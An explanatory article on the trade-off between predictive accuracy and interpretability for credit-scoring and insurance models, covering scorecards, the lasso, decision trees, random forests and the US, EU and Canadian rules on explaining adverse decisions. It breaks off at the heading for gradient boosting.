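# Accuracy versus interpretability for tree ensembles and other opaque tabular models in regulated business

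## Tabular prediction, sparse models and the meaning of interpretability

Tabular prediction uses a table of past cases to estimate an unknown outcome for a new case. Banks use it to estimate who will default on a loan, and insurers to estimate who will make a claim and for how much. A lender's table has one row for each past borrower and one column for each variable, such as monthly income, the number of late payments or the share of available credit in use. A last column shows whether the borrower defaulted. An analyst uses this table to fit a model, which is a rule for turning the other columns into a probability of default. When somebody new applies, the lender enters that person's values into the model and compares the resulting probability with a cut-off. If the probability is 7% and the cut-off is 5%, the lender rejects the application, and the applicant will probably want to know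 why.

How easily the lender can answer depends on the kind of model. A trained person can inspect and follow the full rule of a readable model (researchers often say "inherently interpretable"), but an opaque model's rule is too large for that. The most common opaque models for tabular data are tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees and usually predict better than the short formulas that banks have relied on for decades. Statisticians have argued since at least 2001 about how much accuracy, if any, a firm gives up by staying with a readable model.

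### From a table to a scorecard

Building the table already takes some judgement. For the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), staff took the June 2003 credit records of about 300,000 Americans, with 312 summary variables per person, and followed them for 18 months. They classed a person as "bad" if any account fell 90 days or more behind, or ended in bankruptcy, repossession, charge-off or collection. A "good" person had a clean record apart from at most one short delay. Staff excluded people in between and people with too little credit history to score, which left 200,437 rows. Someone has to choose what counts as "default" in a table like this, and a different choice would give a different model.

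The usual model for a yes-or-no outcome in banking is logistic regression. It multiplies each variable $x_j$ by a coefficient $\beta_j$, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p$$

The total $z$ is the logarithm of the odds of default, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. Adding one unit to $x_j$ therefore multiplies those odds by $e^{\beta_j}$, whatever the values of the other variables. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

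The catch is that every effect on $z$ is a straight line. An extra 1,000 of monthly income counts the same for a poor applicant as for a rich one. Credit analysts get round this by cutting each variable into bands and replacing the raw value with the band's "weight of evidence". *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$\mathrm{WoE}_k = \ln\left(\frac{g_k/G}{b_k/B}\right)$$

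Here $g_k$ and $b_k$ are the numbers of good and bad borrowers in band $k$, and $G$ and $B$ are the totals. Poretschkin (2026) does this calculation in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, using a public data set of 150,000 borrowers and ten variables. In the 105,000 rows used for fitting, the top income band holds 13.7% of the good borrowers but only 8.7% of the bad ones, so its weight of evidence is about 0.45. The band from 2,692 to 4,000 a month has a weight of −0.34.

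The last step turns the formula into points. The analyst multiplies each weight of evidence by its coefficient and rescales, so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. The documentation of Toad, a software package for building scorecards, shows the arithmetic. If 20 points are to double the odds, each unit of log-odds is worth 20/ln 2, or 28.85 points. If 600 points are to mean 50 good borrowers for each bad one, the score is 487.1 + 28.85 × ln(odds). An excerpt from a scorecard in Poretschkin looks like this:

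| Monthly income | Points | Times 30–59 days late | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Up to 3,000 | −4 | 1 | −13 |
| 3,000–5,000 | −3 | 2 or more | −29 |
| 5,000–7,000 | 0 | | |
| 7,000–10,000 | 3 | | |
| 10,000 or more | 5 | | |

A clerk could apply this scorecard by hand. One late payment lowers the score by 21 points compared with none, which roughly halves the odds of repayment, since every 20 points doubles them. A missing income gets 2 points because borrowers with no recorded income defaulted less often than borrowers overall (5.5% against 6.7%).

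### Sparse models and the lasso

With 312 candidate variables, somebody or something has to choose. A model that uses only a few of those available is sparse. The Federal Reserve staff chose step by step, adding one variable at a time. The trouble with such methods, as Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, pointed out, is that a variable is either in or out, so a small change in the data can produce a very different model. His alternative, the lasso, fits the coefficients and selects the variables in one go. For a numerical outcome $y$ it minimises

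$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second is a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the analyst usually sets its strength, $\lambda$, by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best. Tibshirani wrote the penalty as a cap on that sum, which is equivalent. For a yes-or-no outcome, the error term of logistic regression replaces the squared error. The variables need a common scale first, or their units would affect how heavily each one is penalized.

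The lasso can set coefficients to exactly zero because its penalty rises by $\lambda$ for each unit of a coefficient's absolute size, however small the coefficient is. If moving a coefficient slightly away from zero improves the fit by less than it adds to the penalty, the best value is zero. Ridge regression, an older method, penalises squared coefficients instead. The square of a tiny number is close to zero, so giving every variable at least a small coefficient nearly always improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. When the variables are uncorrelated, ridge divides every coefficient by the same number, while the lasso subtracts the same amount from each one's absolute size and stops at zero.

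Tibshirani tried the lasso on prostate cancer data, using eight clinical measures to predict the level of a blood marker. The lasso set five coefficients to zero and shrank the other three by similar amounts, from 0.69, 0.32 and 0.23 to 0.56, 0.16 and 0.10, even though these variables were correlated. The resulting formula is shorter, but its remaining coefficients are too small by design. The correlation also makes it hard to tell whether the three remaining variables are the ones that matter.

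### A single decision tree

A decision tree replaces the formula with a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has ever paid late and, if not, whether more than 80% of the available credit is in use. Each path ends in a leaf, and the predicted probability of default is the share of past borrowers in that leaf who defaulted.

To grow the tree, the algorithm tries every variable and many thresholds and keeps the split that best separates defaulters from the rest. A common measure is entropy, $H = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the proportion of each outcome in a group. A group with equal numbers of good and bad borrowers has an entropy of 1, and a group with only one kind has 0. The best split gives the two resulting groups the lowest average entropy, weighted by their size. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each group until a stopping rule applies,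 such as a minimum number of borrowers per leaf.

Trees pick up thresholds without anyone having to specify bands, as well as interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another. Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who helped to invent CART, one of the standard tree methods, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Single trees are also unstable. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the rows, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error.

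### Measuring accuracy

A model can fit its training data very well just by memorising chance patterns. Analysts therefore set some rows aside as test data, fit the model on the rest, and measure accuracy only on the test data. Poretschkin set aside 30% of the rows.

Accuracy is a poor measure when defaults are rare. In that data set, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is right about 93% of the time but useless. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Of Poretschkin's two scorecards, the one with automated banding reached 0.852 and the one made largely by hand reached 0.850.

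AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halve every predicted probability and it stays the same, though a lender who set interest rates from those numbers would soon be in trouble. For amounts, such as the cost of an insurance claim, the usual measure is the root mean squared error:

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for case $i$. It is in the units of the outcome, and squaring makes large misses count heavily. Errors of 100, 100 and 700 average 300, but their RMSE is 412.

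### What people mean by interpretability

Interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no agreed measures, partly because people use the word to mean different things. A bank's validator, who checks models before the bank uses them, wants to read the whole model and work out how it would treat new applicants. A refused applicant wants to know why she was refused. A credit manager may only want to know which variables matter overall.

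*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) separates simulatability, where a person can work through the entire calculation, from decomposability, where each part has its own meaning. It classes decision trees as simulatable and linear models, including the lasso, as decomposable. For business purposes, it is more useful to separate understanding a whole model from explaining a single decision, because a model can allow one without the other. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a model that refuses a loan if any one of several hundred short rules applies. Nobody would read all the rules, yet every refused applicant could have a short and complete reason, such as a recent delinquency together with a high percentage of delinquent accounts.

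A sparse scorecard meets all three wants. The whole model fits on a page. For a single refusal, each variable's contribution is its weight of evidence times its coefficient, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sets out. The range of points for each variable shows how much it matters. In the excerpt above, late payments can move the score by 37 points and income by only 9.

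Even with a scorecard, explaining a single decision requires a point of comparison. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who has a low income and one late payment. Compared with approved applicants who have spotless records, the late payment is the main reason for the refusal. If the comparison is instead with approved applicants who had also been late once, the same scorecard gives income as the main reason, because the late payment no longer explains any of the difference.

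### When coefficients mislead

When variables are correlated, a model's coefficients can be misleading as facts about borrowers. Suppose income and credit limit, put on a common scale, are nearly identical across customers. Then only the sum of their two coefficients affects the prediction. Coefficients of −0.6 for income and 0 for credit limit, of −0.3 and −0.3, or of −1.0 and +0.4 all give practically the same probabilities, though in the last pair a higher credit limit seems to raise the risk. The lasso penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes, so it rules out the last pair, where that sum is 1.4 instead of 0.6. It has almost no basis for choosing between the first two, so chance variation in the sample determines whether credit limit appears in the model at all. The signs of lasso coefficients can also be unreliable. Tibshirani showed that with three or more variables and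 at least moderate correlation, a lasso coefficient can have the opposite sign from the ordinary least-squares one.

Breiman called the wider phenomenon the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. With 30 variables there are about 140,000 possible five-variable regressions, and typically many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. In the three such equations he wrote out as an illustration, only one variable appears more than once, so each equation suggests a different set of important variables.

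As a partial remedy, scorecard builders compute a variance inflation factor for each variable, $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of its variation that the other variables account for. Poretschkin dropped any variable with a factor above 10, meaning that the others accounted for more than 90% of its variation. This removes near-duplicates but leaves many milder correlations. Rudin sees an advantage in having many equally accurate models, since an expert can pick the most sensible one. That seems right for prediction, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to know which variables matter, because the answer depends on which model the bank picked.

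### Breiman and Rudin

Breiman argued in a 2001 paper that most of his fellow statisticians assumed a simple formula for how the data arose, then drew conclusions from its coefficients without checking how well it predicted. If the formula was a poor description of the real process, the conclusions might be wrong. He preferred to judge models by their accuracy on test data, and the most accurate ones were hard to understand. He gave random forests, his own method of combining many varied trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. In prediction, he wrote, "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". He advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works, because he thought an accurate model gave more trustworthy information about the world.

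In one of the published replies, Bruce Hoadley of Fair, Isaac, the credit-scoring firm behind the FICO score, reported that a scorecard with 27 variables had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman answered that Fair, Isaac was an exception. Hoadley's scorecard also had 162 separate point weights, so its simplicity is open to question.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, takes the opposite position. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, she calls it a myth that greater accuracy "necessarily" means less interpretability. She finds that complex and simple methods often perform about the same on structured data with meaningful variables, once the data has been carefully prepared. She adds that interpretable models help analysts spot errors in the data, so the final model may end up more accurate. For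 high-stakes decisions, she rejects using an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, she argues, so any less faithful explanation must be wrong somewhere. She suggests a rule barring firms from using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists, and a milder rule requiring firms to report how well interpretable models perform.

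Rudin's theoretical argument uses Breiman's Rashomon effect to argue against him. If many different models are about equally accurate, some of them are probably simple. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, links this to noise. Two borrowers with identical records can have different outcomes, so no model can predict default perfectly, and there is less for a complex model's extra detail to capture. She does not expect the argument to hold to the same extent where the inputs determine the answer, as in recognising a chair in a photograph.

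In the same paper, Rudin suggests that by "simple" Breiman meant linear formulas and CART trees, and she agrees that those are often too crude. Her own definition includes additive models, which give each variable a curve instead of a line, and small trees that a computer has optimised as a whole instead of split by split. Both could be right about the models they had in mind, which narrows the disagreement considerably. But the noise argument also requires that the simple models can approximate the complex ones well enough. For lenders and insurers, that is very nearly the point in dispute, and only measurements on their kind of data can settle it.

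## What regulators require firms to explain

US and EU credit law both allow lenders to use opaque models but require them to explain some of their decisions. What counts as an explanation depends on who receives it. A refused applicant has a right to the reasons for the refusal. The bank's validators, and the supervisors who examine the bank, want evidence that the model works and that somebody understands its limits.

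### Refused applicants in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles every refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons (U.S. Code, 2020). The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must either give its principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" or citing internal policy is not enough.

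The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, is more relevant to models. The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must name every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see how it relates to repaying a loan, as with the age of a car. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The CFPB does not require a fixed number of reasons, but it considers more than four unlikely to help.

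The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of picking the reasons from a scoring system. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The average can come from applicants who only just passed or from all applicants. The two averages can give different reasons, and a notice based on either would comply. The choice of comparison also changed the answer for the refused applicant in the earlier scorecard example. Suppose that she earns 2,500 a month (−4 points) and has one late payment (−13 points), and that applicants who only just passed average 2 points for income and −10 for late payments. The shortfalls are then 6 and 3, so income is the main reason. If all applicants average 0 and 5, the shortfalls are 4 and 18, so the late payment is the main reason.

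A lender may use any other method that gives results "substantially similar" to one of these two. That leaves room for tree ensembles, but the standard is hard to apply to them. Both approved methods assume that each factor has its own points, while an ensemble produces one number from all the variables together. The lender needs a separate calculation to divide that number among the variables. It is unclear how anyone could check that the result resembles what the approved methods would have given, since an ensemble has no points to apply them to.

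Many lenders also feed a credit report or a credit bureau's score into their own model. Telling the applicant that a credit report played a part does not satisfy Regulation B. If overdue debts in the report led to the refusal, the notice must mention them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires the lender to disclose the bureau's score and the key factors behind it, but under the CFPB commentary, this disclosure does not replace the lender's own reasons. If the model's score is borderline and a member of staff then reviews the application and refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the review.

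### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

In 2022 the CFPB applied these duties directly to opaque models. Its Circular 2022-03 took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if it then cannot give specific and accurate reasons. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. A second circular in 2023 warned lenders against ticking the closest reason on a sample form when the real reason was different.

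The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in *Withdrawn Guidance*. A circular is only the agency's reading of the law, and the Act, Regulation B and the official commentary all remain in force, including the requirement that reasons describe the factors actually scored. Appendix C to the regulation also contains much the same warning about sample forms. Lenders no longer have a federal statement of how the old wording applies to new models, particularly on whether an approximate explanation is accurate enough. A court could still reach the circulars' conclusions from the text of the regulation.

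In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, effective 21 July, but left the provisions on refusal notices unchanged. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, confirms this in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes the main change as the removal of the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group more than others. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court to set the rule aside.

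The change still indirectly affects the choice of model. Under the old test, a lender whose model had unequal effects had to consider whether a less harmful model could meet the same business need. This gave lenders a legal reason to build and compare alternatives, and they might well have found a readable model among them. That legal reason now comes from other laws, mainly the Fair Housing Act for home loans and state statutes for other credit.

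### Customers in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent. When a firm relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

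In December 2023 the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, what lay behind her score. It gave her the score and a general outline of the method but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. For years credit agencies had answered requests under these articles by saying that they only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. The Court reasoned that if it accepted this answer, nobody would have to explain anything, because the agency would say that it had decided nothing and the bank would not have the information.

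*SCHUFA* settled who has to explain an automated decision but left open what the explanation should contain, which the Court addressed in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

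This standard is stricter than Regulation B in one respect, since a bare list of factors gives little idea of how the firm used them. A readable model is not itself an explanation either. A lender could send a customer its entire scorecard and still fail to meet the standard if she could not work out from it why she was refused. The lender would still have to write an explanation, though the scorecard would make it easier to write and check.

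Firms can no longer rely on trade secrecy as a complete defence against explaining a decision. If a firm believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation, case by case. The Court did not order firms to publish their algorithms, and a short explanation of one result will usually reveal much less than a formula would.

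Article 22 covers only decisions taken *solely* by automated means, so a bank can have an employee approve each refusal and then argue about how much the employee contributed. The new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) largely closes this gap for consumer loans. Its Article 18(8), which applies from 20 November 2026 through national legislation, covers any creditworthiness assessment that *involves* automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also state a view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive covers most consumer credit up to 100,000 euros but excludes mortgages.

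Article 86 of the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing a person's creditworthiness. It applies only where no other EU law already provides it, so in lending it may be used mainly for mortgages and other credit outside the directive.

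It is uncertain when Article 86 will start to apply. The Act as adopted in 2024 set the date at 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the obligations for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, to December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which the Commission also proposed to postpone. An applicant refused credit in 2026 has a stronger claim to an explanation under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

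### Insurance prices

Insurers' duties are less uniform, and their customers are more often charged a higher price than refused. In the United States, an insurer that charges more because of a credit report must send a notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. For new customers, who have no earlier price to compare with, the Supreme Court held in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) that "more" means more than they would have paid if the insurer had ignored their credit score. A customer whose score made no difference was therefore owed no notice. The law thus fixes the baseline, unlike Regulation B, but the notice does not explain the whole price. New York's insurance regulator asks for more in its Circular Letter No. 7 of 2024. If an insurer uses AI or outside consumer data, its reasons for a refusal or a higher rate should include details of all the information behind the decision and where it came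 from. In the EU, the AI Act's high-risk list includes pricing for life and health insurance but not for car or home insurance.

### Validators and bank supervisors

A validator wants to know whether the model will fail and how the bank would notice, and she has the model, the data and probably several weeks to find out. From 2011 the main US guidance on this was SR 11-7, a supervisory letter. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, including tree ensembles that score loan applications.

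The first of two passages relevant to opaque models concerns inherent risk, which comes from how a model is built. This risk rises with the model's complexity and the number of assumptions it needs. Inherent risk and the model's importance to the bank together determine how much scrutiny is appropriate. An ensemble that decides on a large loan book would therefore normally need more testing than a scorecard doing the same job, and the bank would have to weigh that extra work against any gain in accuracy.

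The second passage covers validation of models that have no underlying theory to examine. In a logistic regression, a validator can check whether each coefficient has a sensible sign and whether straight-line effects are plausible. An ensemble of several hundred trees has nothing comparable to check. The agencies accept that for some models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory. A bank could, for example, run a scorecard alongside its ensemble and investigate the applicants on whom the two disagree. The "or" means that a validator could approve a model after benchmarking alone, without an explanation of any single prediction. Benchmarking may be reasonable evidence that the model ranks borrowers well, but it doesn't explain to an applicant why she was refused.

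Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, although a footnote preserves their power to act on violations of law and on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance under the title *Model Risk Management* (2026) and rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time. The agencies also plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI, so the guidance may change further.

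In November 2026 the OCC followed with a framework for its examiners. Following a September executive order, it uses the term "super intelligence" for what earlier rules called artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) lists credit decisions among the uses it has in mind, but a footnote refers non-generative models back to the April guidance, so the framework matters less for tree ensembles than its title suggests. A bank may classify each use of AI by the consequences of failure, the system's freedom to act and the degree of human oversight, instead of by technical sophistication. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework sets no new expectations for banks and leaves their legal duties unchanged. The OCC does recognise in the framework that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain.

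Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks this is far too little (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group argues that the framework does not deal with models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, and that it leaves banks to work out for themselves how AI affects fair lending. It wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

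Part of that demand is already law, since Regulation B applies to a refusal whatever model produced it. The group's argument about enforcement is stronger. A right to accurate reasons is worth little if nobody tests their accuracy, and an applicant cannot test it from a letter. An examiner with access to the model could test it, but neither the April guidance nor the framework sets out how. Better Markets also complains that the OCC is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. This complaint has some merit, because the framework does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI, yet Morrison Foerster reports a passage that allows boards to establish one.

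Canada, by contrast, is broadening its coverage. The federal supervisor's Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks and expressly includes AI and machine-learning models. Institutions are to give each model a risk rating and match the depth of their review to it. This again makes a complex model more expensive to keep but does not forbid it.

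### Whether an opaque model is lawful

None of these texts prohibits a type of model or adopts Rudin's proposed ban on opaque models where an interpretable one is equally accurate. Benchmarking under SR 26-2 comes closest to her milder reporting rule, but it is optional and the bank keeps the results to itself.

The GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions apply equally to simple and opaque models, so a bank cannot avoid them by simplifying its model. If a computer applies a ten-line scorecard and nobody reviews the result, Article 22 covers that decision just as it would cover one from an ensemble.

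Regulation B comes closer to limiting which models a lender can use. A lender that cannot find out which factors led to a refusal cannot send a lawful notice, so it cannot lawfully refuse people with that model. Whether this rules out a particular ensemble depends on how good the available explanations are. Lenders can argue that the commentary expressly allows different methods of selecting reasons. A critic who shares Rudin's view would reply that whichever method a lender chooses must still be right about what the model did. Both readings fit the text, and the 2022 circular, which leaned towards the second, has been withdrawn.

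### Five tests for an explanation

Together, the rules imply five tests. Four come fairly directly from the texts, and the fifth, stability, is inferred from the duty to be accurate.

| Test | Where it comes from | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Regulation B | "You did not reach our qualifying score" |
| Faithful | Regulation B; *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Naming income when late payments drove the score |
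| Stable | Implied by the duty to be accurate | Repeating the same calculation gives a different main reason |
| Understandable | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*; Consumer Credit Directive | A printout of every tree in the ensemble |
| Usable to contest the decision | GDPR; Consumer Credit Directive | A reason too vague to reveal an error in the customer's data |

Two lenders can lawfully give different reasons for the same refusal, because Regulation B allows more than one baseline. But once a lender has picked a method, its stated reasons should not depend on random numbers the software draws. Otherwise, at least some notices will reflect noise in the calculation rather than the model.

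The last test is mainly European. An American notice that gives "length of residence" as the reason is specific and may be faithful, but the applicant has to guess whether her residence was too short or too long. She might still notice that the lender has her address wrong, but she wouldn't know what to change before applying again.

The tests can also conflict, because a full account of an ensemble with 300 variables would be faithful but unreadable, while a list of four reasons leaves out most of the calculation. A short list can mislead when variables are correlated. Suppose a lender records late payments in six overlapping ways, each of which lowers an applicant's score by 5 points, while low income lowers it by 8. If the lender ranks the variables one at a time, income comes first, although late payments lower the score by 30 points in all. Grouping the six variables would correct this,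 but the commentary on Regulation B contains no instruction to do so, and the lender has to decide which variables belong together.

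## How bagged and boosted trees predict, and why they are hard to read

A lender that scores applicants with a tree ensemble accepts extra work in writing refusal notices and satisfying its validators because the ensemble usually predicts better than a scorecard. Some of the gain comes from patterns that even a single tree can represent but a plain points table can't. The rest comes from combining hundreds of trees, which corrects many of the errors each tree makes alone but also makes the model hard to read.

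### What a single tree can represent

Suppose that two yes-or-no risk factors, a recent late payment and a recent job change, divide a lender's borrowers into four groups of equal size. Neither factor matters alone, but borrowers with both default five times as often as everybody else. A logistic regression with one coefficient per factor cannot reproduce this:

| Group | Actual default rate | Logistic regression | Tree of depth two |
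|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 5% | 2.3% | 5% |
| Late payment only | 5% | 7.7% | 5% |
| Job change only | 5% | 7.7% | 5% |
| Both factors | 25% | 22.3% | 25% |

Each factor has to multiply the odds of default by the same amount for everyone, and the best-fitting multiplier is about 3.5 for each factor. The predicted odds for a borrower with both factors are therefore about 12 times those for a borrower with neither, although the real ratio is 6.3. The predictions are too low for borrowers with neither factor or both, and too high for those with one.

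A tree has no such restriction. Its first split separates borrowers who have not paid late, 5% of whom default, from those who have, 15% of whom default. It then splits the late payers by job changes, and the default rate is 5% for those who have not changed jobs and 25% for those who have. An analyst could fix the logistic regression by adding a variable for borrowers with both factors, but she would have to think of that pair first, and the 312 variables in the Federal Reserve's credit data form 48,516 pairs.

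How much the error matters depends on what the lender does with the predictions. With a cut-off of 6%, the logistic regression would turn away both middle groups, which make up half of all borrowers and have a real risk of 5%. Yet both models have an AUC of 0.708, because they differ only in how they rank the three groups with a 5% default rate, and the order of equally risky groups does not affect AUC. A comparison based on AUC alone would therefore show no benefit from the tree.

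Trees find thresholds and approximate curves with a series of steps. A scorecard with well-chosen bands already does both, one variable at a time, so a tree mainly adds interactions between variables.

Some simple patterns are hard for trees. Each split uses one column, so a tree can only approximate a ratio such as debt to income in steps, with many splits. Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues (2026) found in *TabPrep* that tree-based models did much worse than other methods on data sets with known arithmetic relations of this kind. Adding the ratio to the table as a new column largely solves the problem. Replacing income with its logarithm makes almost no difference to a tree, because the borrowers stay in the same order.

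The usual algorithm can also miss an interaction that a tree could represent. It picks the best split at each step without looking ahead, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) points out that this often leads to a tree that is not the best overall. Suppose the default rates in the example were instead 5% for borrowers with neither factor, 20% for those with either one alone and 5% for those with both. Borrowers with and without a late payment would then default equally often, at 12.5%, as would borrowers with and without a job change. Neither factor would look worth splitting on, although a tree that split on one and then the other would describe the data exactly.

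### Bagging and random forests

The bigger problem with a single tree is that it is unstable, and a lender would not want an applicant's score to depend on a few rows of training data. Breiman's remedy was bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregation".

The algorithm first draws a bootstrap sample by picking rows from the training data at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many rows as the original. Some borrowers therefore appear several times, and about a third do not appear at all. The algorithm then grows a deep tree on this sample. It repeats both steps, typically a few hundred times, and averages the trees' predictions. For a yes-or-no answer, it can take a majority vote instead. One tree might split income at 2,900 and another at 3,100, so averaging turns a sudden jump in the prediction into a more gradual change.

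To see how much averaging helps, take one applicant and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single tree's prediction for her, over all the training samples that the lender might have drawn. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two trees' predictions. The average of $B$ trees then has the variance

$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{B}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\rho = 0.3$ and $B = 100$, this comes to 0.307, less than a third of the variance of one tree. Growing 1,000 trees instead lowers it only to 0.3007. Adding trees shrinks only the second term, so beyond a certain point the only way to improve is to make the trees less correlated. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.1 would reduce the variance of the 100-tree average to 0.109.

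Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman explain in their textbook chapter *Random Forests* that the correlation $\rho$ describes how two trees' predictions vary together across training samples, rather than how similar the trees in one finished forest are. Suppose many lenders each grow a forest on their own random sample from the same population, and we take two trees from each forest. If both trees' predictions for the applicant tend to be too high at the same lenders, because those lenders' samples happened to contain many defaulters like her, $\rho$ is high. Averaging trees grown on one lender's data cannot remove that error.

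A random forest lowers $\rho$ by adding a second source of randomness. Before each split, the algorithm picks a few variables at random and considers only those. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual number is the square root of the number of variables, so about 17 of 312. A dominant variable, such as the number of late payments, is then often unavailable, so different trees reach their predictions through different splits.

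Considering only a random subset of variables at each split makes the trees less correlated, but it also makes each tree less accurate. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) shows how far this trade-off can go, using an artificial problem with ten classes, 1,000 yes-or-no variables and 1,000 training rows. When the algorithm considered 25 variables at each split, the individual trees were wrong 60% of the time, but the forest was wrong only 2.8% of the time, compared with a lowest achievable error of 1%. With a single randomly chosen variable at each split, the trees were even less correlated, but they were wrong 80% of the time and the forest's error rose to 10.7%.

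Breiman also used real credit data, the records of 1,000 German borrowers with 24 variables. The forest misclassified 24.4% of borrowers, compared with 33.3% for its individual trees. The individual trees did worse than approving everybody, which would have misclassified only the 30% of borrowers who were bad risks. These trees were deliberately rough, though, and a carefully grown single tree would probably have done better.

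Random selection of variables can make a forest less accurate if few of the variables matter. In a simulation in the textbook chapter, only two variables were relevant and 100 were noise. Each split had only a 19% chance of being able to use either relevant variable, and the forest did clearly worse than boosting. With six relevant variables the chance was 46%, and the noise did little harm.

Averaging also does not remove systematic errors. If every tree tends to underestimate the risk of a certain kind of borrower, so will the forest. Because of the term $\rho\sigma^2$, a forest's prediction still depends partly on which borrowers the lender happened to sample. *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests* (Wager, Hastie and Efron, 2013) develops ways to estimate this remaining variance from the bootstrap samples the forest already uses.

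### Gradient boosting

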